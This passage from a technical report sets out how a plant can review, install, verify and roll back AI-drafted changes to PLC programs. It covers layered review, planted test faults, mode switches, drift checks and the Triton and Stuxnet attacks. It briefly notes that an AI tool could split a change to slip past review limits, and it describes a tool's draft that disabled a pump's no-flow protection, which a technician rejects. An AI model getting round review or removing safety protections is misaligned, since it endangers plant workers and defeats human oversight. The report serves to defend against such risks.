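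A limit on the number of lines alone would be easy to get around, because an AI tool can split a 300-line change into ten pieces that make sense only together. Limiting each request to one purpose is better. If the plant batches requests to reduce the number of approvals, it should keep a separate diff for each purpose and another for the combined result.

Size is a poor guide to danger anyway, since the pump change alters a single character. A plant could set the depth of review by what might happen if the change is wrong:

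| Change | Minimum review |
|---|---|
| Colour or layout of an operator screen | One approver reads the diff and compares screenshots |
| Delay or setpoint for ordinary equipment | The approver also checks the value against the equipment's own data |
| Interlock, alarm limit or new sequence | A controls engineer and a process-safety reviewer each work through the failure cases |

The plant should assign each program block to a level in advance, because a drafter in a hurry has an incentive to choose the lowest level and an AI tool might choose it by mistake. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) proposes a similar layered workflow for office software. According to Rahman and colleagues, its designers worked with 17 practitioners and then surveyed 43, so the workflow has support from potential users but no measured improvement in the faults they find.

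A separate process-safety reviewer would supply knowledge that a controls engineer may lack. The studies above support this only indirectly, mainly through the faults that depended on the rules of a trade. With two reviewers, each may assume the other has checked the difficult part. Giving them different questions reduces this risk. The controls engineer is responsible for checking whether the program stops the pump after 8 seconds, and the safety reviewer for checking whether 8 seconds is acceptable for that pump.

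A plant could test whether these measures work by occasionally adding a deliberately faulty change to the approver's queue, such as a delay above a pump's limit, and recording whether the approver rejects it. Researchers use deliberate faults to measure reviewers in experiments, as Tufano and colleagues did, but using them routinely in a plant is this report's proposal. The release software should store the hash of each deliberately faulty package and refuse to install it, even with a valid approval. Approvers should know about the practice, which may also keep them more alert.

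Measuring how reliably an approver catches planted errors takes a long time. If an approver catches 14 out of 20, the measured rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 percent. At one planted error a month, even this rough estimate takes 20 months. A small site would do better to discuss each miss than to calculate a rate. It would also do better not to punish anyone over the results, because approvers will then start rejecting harmless changes to be safe.

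The last remedy, also a proposal, is a cap on approvals per shift. The best argument for it is that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, however many arrived. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists reviewer fatigue and automation bias among the questions that still need controlled and field studies, so there is no well-founded number to copy. A plant could base its first cap on the time available for review. If an interlock change takes 45 minutes to review properly and the approver has two hours a day for reviews, the cap would be two such changes a day, with more allowed for changes to screen colours.

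A cap creates a queue that managers will dislike. The software company faced the same problem and mostly avoided it by letting changes bypass human review. Among changes that still received a substantive human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. A plant that keeps the cap has to train more approvers or let the AI tool draft less. Urgent repairs need an exception, but if exceptions become routine, the plant has too few approvers for the number of changes it is making.

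## How does the approved version reach the controller, and how is that checked?

The approver has signed the record for the line 1 pump, but the controller still runs the 5-second version. Nine steps remain in the invented example, in which line 1 stops for cleaning on Wednesday morning.

| Step | Who acts | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the approved package by its hash | Release software, under the release account | No stored package has the hash `d2a8`, or the approval has expired |
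| 2. Check the controller's identity and firmware | Release software | The serial number or firmware differs from the record, or the controller doesn't respond |
| 3. Save the running program | Release software | The saved copy is incomplete or differs from the baseline, `77f0` |
| 4. Enable programming | Technician at the cabinet, once the operator confirms that line 1 has stopped | The line is still running, or the label on the cabinet names another line |
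| 5. Load the package | Release software | The connection fails, or the controller reports an error |
| 6. Read the program back and compare it | A separate computer with a read-only account | Any unexplained difference |
| 7. Test the function | Operator and technician | The pump stops during a normal start, or still runs after 10 seconds without a flow signal |
| 8. Lock the controller | Technician | A forced signal remains |
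| 9. Close the record | Controls engineer | A result or a name is missing |

A failure in the first four steps only causes a delay, because nobody has changed the program yet. A failure during loading is worse, because the controller may not hold a complete copy of either version. In that case, the technician should keep the pump off until the release software has loaded a complete program and the separate computer has read it back.

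Several minutes can pass between the first checks and the technician's arrival at the cabinet, so the release software applies the installation rule again immediately before step 5.

For the function test, the operator first starts the pump normally and watches for a false stop. The technician then forces the flow signal to "no flow" while liquid keeps moving, and times how long the pump takes to stop with a stopwatch. This is gentler on the pump than cutting off the liquid, though it doesn't test the sensor. The technician has to remove the forced signal before locking the controller, or the pump will keep stopping 8 seconds after every start.

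When the controls engineer closes the record, the release software marks it as used and makes `d2a8` the new baseline. Stouffer and colleagues add an easily forgotten step, which is to disconnect any device connected for the work and remove temporary connections.

### Using the release account

The technician opens the approval record and requests the installation, and a release server logs in to the controller for them using the release account. The technician doesn't know that account's password, so they can't use it later to load something else.

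Commercial products already work somewhat like this. AWS's *Embracing OT-IT Convergence* describes a service from Software Defined Automation that stores controller passwords centrally, so engineers can edit PLC code without having them. The service opens a short-lived connection to the factory only when someone needs it. Employees of Software Defined Automation co-wrote the article, and it contains no test results, so it is evidence that the arrangement exists but not that it is secure.

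AWS also claims that an automated installation takes minutes and can run on hundreds of PLCs in parallel. That could be useful when many PLCs need the same security fix, but it would spread a mistake just as quickly. For changes like the one to the pump, the release server should load only one controller per record and wait until someone is standing in front of that controller.

Every installation uses the same release account, so the log needs to record more than the account name. Stouffer and colleagues recommend that each log entry identify the device, time, account and outcome, and that the clocks of all devices be synchronised. A plant should add the technician's name and the approval record number, or the log will show only that the release account changed line 1.

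### The mode switch and the Triton attack

Many controllers have a physical mode switch, often with a removable key. In the run position, the controller executes its program and rejects a new one, while the program position allows changes. Some Rockwell controllers also have a remote position. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a free list of 20 recommendations that ISA's alliance of automation and security companies helped create, warns that this position lets someone change the program over the network, even while it is running.

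No AI tool, release account or remote attacker can turn a physical key. Someone has to walk to the cabinet to do it, which also gives them a chance to notice which line the cabinet serves.

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning issued with six other US agencies, recommends leaving the switch in the run position, moving it only to load or update software, and returning it immediately afterwards. The agencies also advise checking the program before returning the switch, because the run position locks in whatever program is on the controller. The read-back comparison therefore comes before step 8.

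The best-known case for the switch is the Triton malware, which attackers used in June and August 2017 against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers could have caused serious damage and deaths if the plant had entered an unsafe state. Instead, bugs in Triton led several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely. Investigators then found the malware.

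Triton could work only if the controller's key switch was in the program position, according to a US advisory that AusCERT (2018) republished. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* quotes Kling of Schneider Electric, the controllers' manufacturer, who said the plant had left the key in that position and called this probably the most significant of the plant's several mistakes. Schneider Electric had an interest in blaming its customer and took part in the investigation behind the advisory, so the two accounts are not fully independent. According to both, though, the switch could have blocked this attack. Triton also needed access to the safety network, so the switch wasn't the only missing barrier.

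A switch helps only if people keep it in the right position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) relayed Schneider Electric's advice to keep controllers in locked cabinets, never leave them in program mode, and remove and secure the key. The FBI recommends change management for the key positions of safety controllers and regular audits of the keys. Operators should also see an alarm whenever a controller isn't in run mode. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* suggests repeating that alarm towards the end of the shift. On line 1, this would alert operators if a technician loaded the new delay, tested it and went home without turning the switch back to run.

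Some controllers have no physical switch. The usual substitute is password protection in the programming software, which the FBI and its partners recommend enabling. It is weaker than a switch because someone who steals the password can use it from any computer that can connect to the controller.

### How a read-back comparison can fail

The simplest read-back comparison is to retrieve the compiled program from the controller, compute its hash and check that it is `d2a8`. Not every controller allows this, and even a matching hash has limits.

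Some controllers hold only the compiled program, so they can't return source code. An engineer can't read the compiled program line by line, so a comparison can show that it differs from the approved version but not where. Other controllers can also store a copy of the source. A match between that copy and the approved source is only indirect evidence, because the controller runs the compiled program. Direct evidence comes from comparing the compiled program with the package from the build server.

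According to *Secure PLC Coding Practices*, PLCs generally lack the processing capacity to compute the hash while running, and trying might even crash the controller. It suggests having the engineering software calculate the hash, or using a checksum if a hash isn't feasible. Some PLCs generate a checksum when they receive a new program, and the manufacturer or integrator should document it after the acceptance test at the plant.

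That documented checksum helps with later checks, but it can't confirm the first installation because nobody knew the value beforehand. For line 1, the plant could load the approved package onto a spare controller of the same model and firmware and record the checksum. If the checksum depends only on the program, line 1's checksum should match.

The checksums may differ even though both controllers behave identically. Recompiling the same source can change the checksum, which is another reason to install the stored package. If the controller adds data during loading, the plant has to confirm the installation another way and can use the checksum only to detect later changes. Ignoring the mismatch would be a mistake, because people who get used to dismissing harmless mismatches will probably dismiss a harmful one too.

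The computer that performs the comparison may also be compromised. Stuxnet is the standard example. O'Murchu's *An indepth look into Stuxnet* calls it the first publicly known worm to target industrial control systems. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* reports that it modified code on Siemens PLCs and hid the changes. An engineer who inspected the program from an infected workstation could therefore have seen nothing wrong.

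For this reason, step 6 uses a computer that wasn't used to draft or install the change, and takes the expected hash from the approval record. This makes it harder for one infected machine to mislead everyone, though an attacker could have infected the second computer too. The comparison covers only the program, so the plant has to check the firmware separately.

The stopwatch test in step 7 doesn't rely on what any workstation displays. It can also reveal that a correctly loaded value hasn't taken effect, which a comparison of files would miss. But it checks only the behaviour someone tries. The FBI and its partners report that attackers at one US site loaded a project file with added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. Because the file also kept the existing logic for downstream functions, a test of normal operation might well have passed.

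The agencies therefore recommend using the manufacturer's integrity-checking tools as well as a visual comparison with known good logic. They mention reusable blocks and the configuration of inputs and outputs. If the pump program calls a shared timer block, an engineer who compares only the main program could miss a change inside that block.

### Changes that avoid the approval record

Even if a plant follows all nine steps, the delay on line 1 can be different a week later, because several ordinary actions change a controller's behaviour without installing a package.

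| Action | What a program comparison finds | What else the plant has to check |
|---|---|---|
| An operator changes a setpoint on a screen | Often nothing, because the code is the same | The current values against the approved setpoint table |
| A technician forces a signal | Often nothing | The controller's list of forced signals |
| Someone bypasses a protection temporarily | A difference if the bypass is in the code, and nothing if it is a wire | A list of active bypasses, and the equipment itself |
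| An engineer edits the running program | A difference, if the edit is still there | Who made the edit, and why |

These actions are often legitimate, because operators have to adjust setpoints and technicians force signals to find faults. The danger is that a temporary setting stays in place after everyone has forgotten why it was made.

The controller can enforce limits on setpoints itself. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* advises against letting an operator screen write directly to a timer and recommends that the PLC check the value first. In its example, someone has set an alarm timer to 5 minutes instead of 1.3 seconds, so the alarm might never sound. The same check on line 2 would reject a delay of 8 seconds, whether it came from an operator or from an AI tool with access to the screen. The limit has to be in the controller as well as on the screen, because a command can reach the controller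 without passing through the screen.

The list also recommends keeping interlocks and timers out of the screen's own code. Plants usually control changes to that code less strictly, and a screen, unlike a PLC, has no list of forced signals or changed values. If the pump's delay ran on the operator screen, a comparison of controller programs would miss any change to it.

A forced signal or bypass needs an owner, a reason and an end time. The control room can display these so that the next shift knows, for example, that the flow sensor on line 1 is being ignored.

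### Comparing with the baseline every day

Drift is any difference between what a controller is running and its baseline. A scheduled comparison checks for drift in the same way as the read-back after installation, but it runs even when nobody suspects a problem. A computer reads the program or checksum from each controller, compares it with the baseline and raises an alarm if they differ. The computer should also read the setpoints and the list of forced signals.

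*Secure PLC Coding Practices* suggests running this check once a day for controllers without a built-in checksum. According to the paper, a daily check won't provide immediate alerts but is good enough to track attempts to change the code. If an edit is equally likely at any hour, a daily check finds it after 12 hours on average and 24 at most. The check finds only changes that are still in place when it runs, so a midnight check will miss a force that someone sets at 09:00 and removes at 15:00.

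A faster method is to have the controller monitor its own checksum and raise an alarm when it changes. The list gives examples for Siemens and Rockwell controllers. On the Rockwell ones, an engineer chooses which kinds of change to monitor, so someone has to decide whether a routine setpoint adjustment should trigger the alarm. This method depends partly on logic inside the controller, which someone changing the program could also remove, so a plant that uses it should keep the daily comparison from outside the controller.

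The comparison needs a read-only account, because a monitoring tool with write access is another way to change the controllers. Stouffer and colleagues warn that automated configuration tools can move large amounts of data over the plant network and may disturb operations. Checking the controllers one at a time during a quiet period reduces that risk.

If the comparison finds a difference, a person should review it before anyone restores the baseline. In the earlier example, the technician's online edit protected a hot bearing, and an automatic restoration would have removed that protection at midnight with nobody watching. The approver for line 1 should be told about the difference the same day and decide whether to keep the change. If nobody can explain the change, the plant should treat it as a possible attack and keep a copy of the changed program as evidence.

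### An urgent repair at night

Suppose the flow sensor on line 1 fails at 02:00 on a Saturday and reports no flow. The pump stops 8 seconds after every start, and a batch will spoil unless the line is running by 06:00. The night technician asks the AI tool for a fix.

The tool's first draft disables the no-flow timer. The technician rejects it because nothing would then stop the pump if it ran dry. The second draft uses a pressure sensor at the pump's outlet, which is already connected to the controller, and treats low pressure as a sign that no liquid is flowing.

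The tool has the same permissions at night as during the day, so it can only submit this draft as a change request. The technician prompted the tool, so they can't approve the change. The plant keeps a list of on-call approvers for each line, and the controls engineer on duty reads the diff at home. The shift supervisor decides separately whether the line may run with a temporary protection.

The engineer notices a gap. If someone closes the valve after the pump, the pressure will stay high although nothing flows, so the pump would keep running against a closed valve. She approves the change for this one batch, with limits:

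- The change affects only the block with the no-flow timer. It doesn't touch an interlock or a safety controller.
- An operator checks that the outlet valve is open before each start, and stays beside the pump's stop button.
- The draft has to compile and pass the usual restart tests. Before the batch continues, the technician forces the pressure signal low and confirms that the pump stops after 8 seconds.
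- The release software may install the change until 03:30, and the plant has to remove it by 14:00.

The last limit covers two deadlines. An approval expires if nobody installs the change in time, and a temporary change also needs a removal date. Without one, the pressure sensor could still be used in place of the flow sensor next year.

The release software can store the night's version as a temporary baseline that expires at 14:00, and run a comparison then. If the temporary version is still on the controller, the comparison raises an alarm. The software shouldn't restore the old program automatically, since the pump might be running. Instead, the day shift replaces the sensor and restores `d2a8`, or asks an approver for a new record with a new deadline.

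If the on-call engineer doesn't answer, the technician calls the next person on the list. If nobody answers, the line stays off and the plant loses the batch. The earlier exception for a site with only one engineer still applies. If the release server has failed, the technician can use a sealed emergency account that expires after a few hours and logs every action.

On Monday, someone who took no part in the repair reviews it. They read the technician's prompt, both drafts, the diff and the test results, and check that no forced signal remains and that the key is back in its place. They also ask whether the repair was urgent and whether the pump ever ran against a closed valve. If it did, a mechanic should inspect the pump. The rejected first draft should also stay in the file so that engineers know the tool proposed removing a protection. If the pressure sensor proves useful as a permanent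 backup, it needs an ordinary change request.

### Rollback

Rollback means returning a controller to an earlier version of its program. Suppose Wednesday's function test fails because the pump is still running after 10 seconds without a flow signal. The operator stops the pump, and the technician wants to restore `77f0`.

The approval record permits only `d2a8`, so the release software would block a rollback to the old program, `77f0`. The approver should therefore authorize rollback in advance by naming `77f0` in the record as the permitted fallback until 10:00. After that, rollback requires a new decision because the old program may no longer suit the equipment.

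The rollback follows the same steps as the installation, including the read-back comparison and the function test. The release software should load the stored package of the approved baseline rather than the copy it saved from the controller in step 3, because that copy could include unapproved changes already on the controller. The FBI and its partners similarly advise verifying that a backup contains no malicious logic before restoring it.

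Plant staff also need to know that their backups work. Stouffer and colleagues recommend keeping copies in a second location and testing restoration. If a test on live equipment would be too dangerous, they suggest a bench test, or at least checking the integrity of the files.

Rollback, which AWS presents as a quick way to undo an unauthorised change, can plausibly do that for the code, but it doesn't restore the physical state. Suppose a program fills a tank, heats the contents and then empties it. If the program fails during heating and an engineer restores the previous version, that version starts from its first step and opens the filling valve while the tank is still full. Unless a level switch closes the valve, the tank overflows, even though the controller is running the approved version.

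Before restarting, the operator has to check that the equipment is in the state the old program's first step requires. If it isn't, the operator may have to drain the tank, close valves by hand or move a machine back to its starting position. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* recommends defining a safe state for restarts in advance, such as switching outputs off or keeping them as they were. The right choice depends on the equipment, because switching off a pump is usually safe if it fills a tank but may be dangerous if it cools a reactor.

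Whether to restore stored values is a separate decision. The engineer will probably want the old setpoints back, but a count of the parts inside a machine has to match what is there now. Restoring yesterday's count could send an arm to a place that already holds a part.

Sometimes it is better to wait before loading either version of the program. If the tank is hot and half full and neither version has a step for that state, the operators can switch to manual operation, which Stouffer and colleagues list among the possible responses to an incident. They can then cool and empty the tank, and the technician can restore the old program once the equipment is in a state the program can start from.
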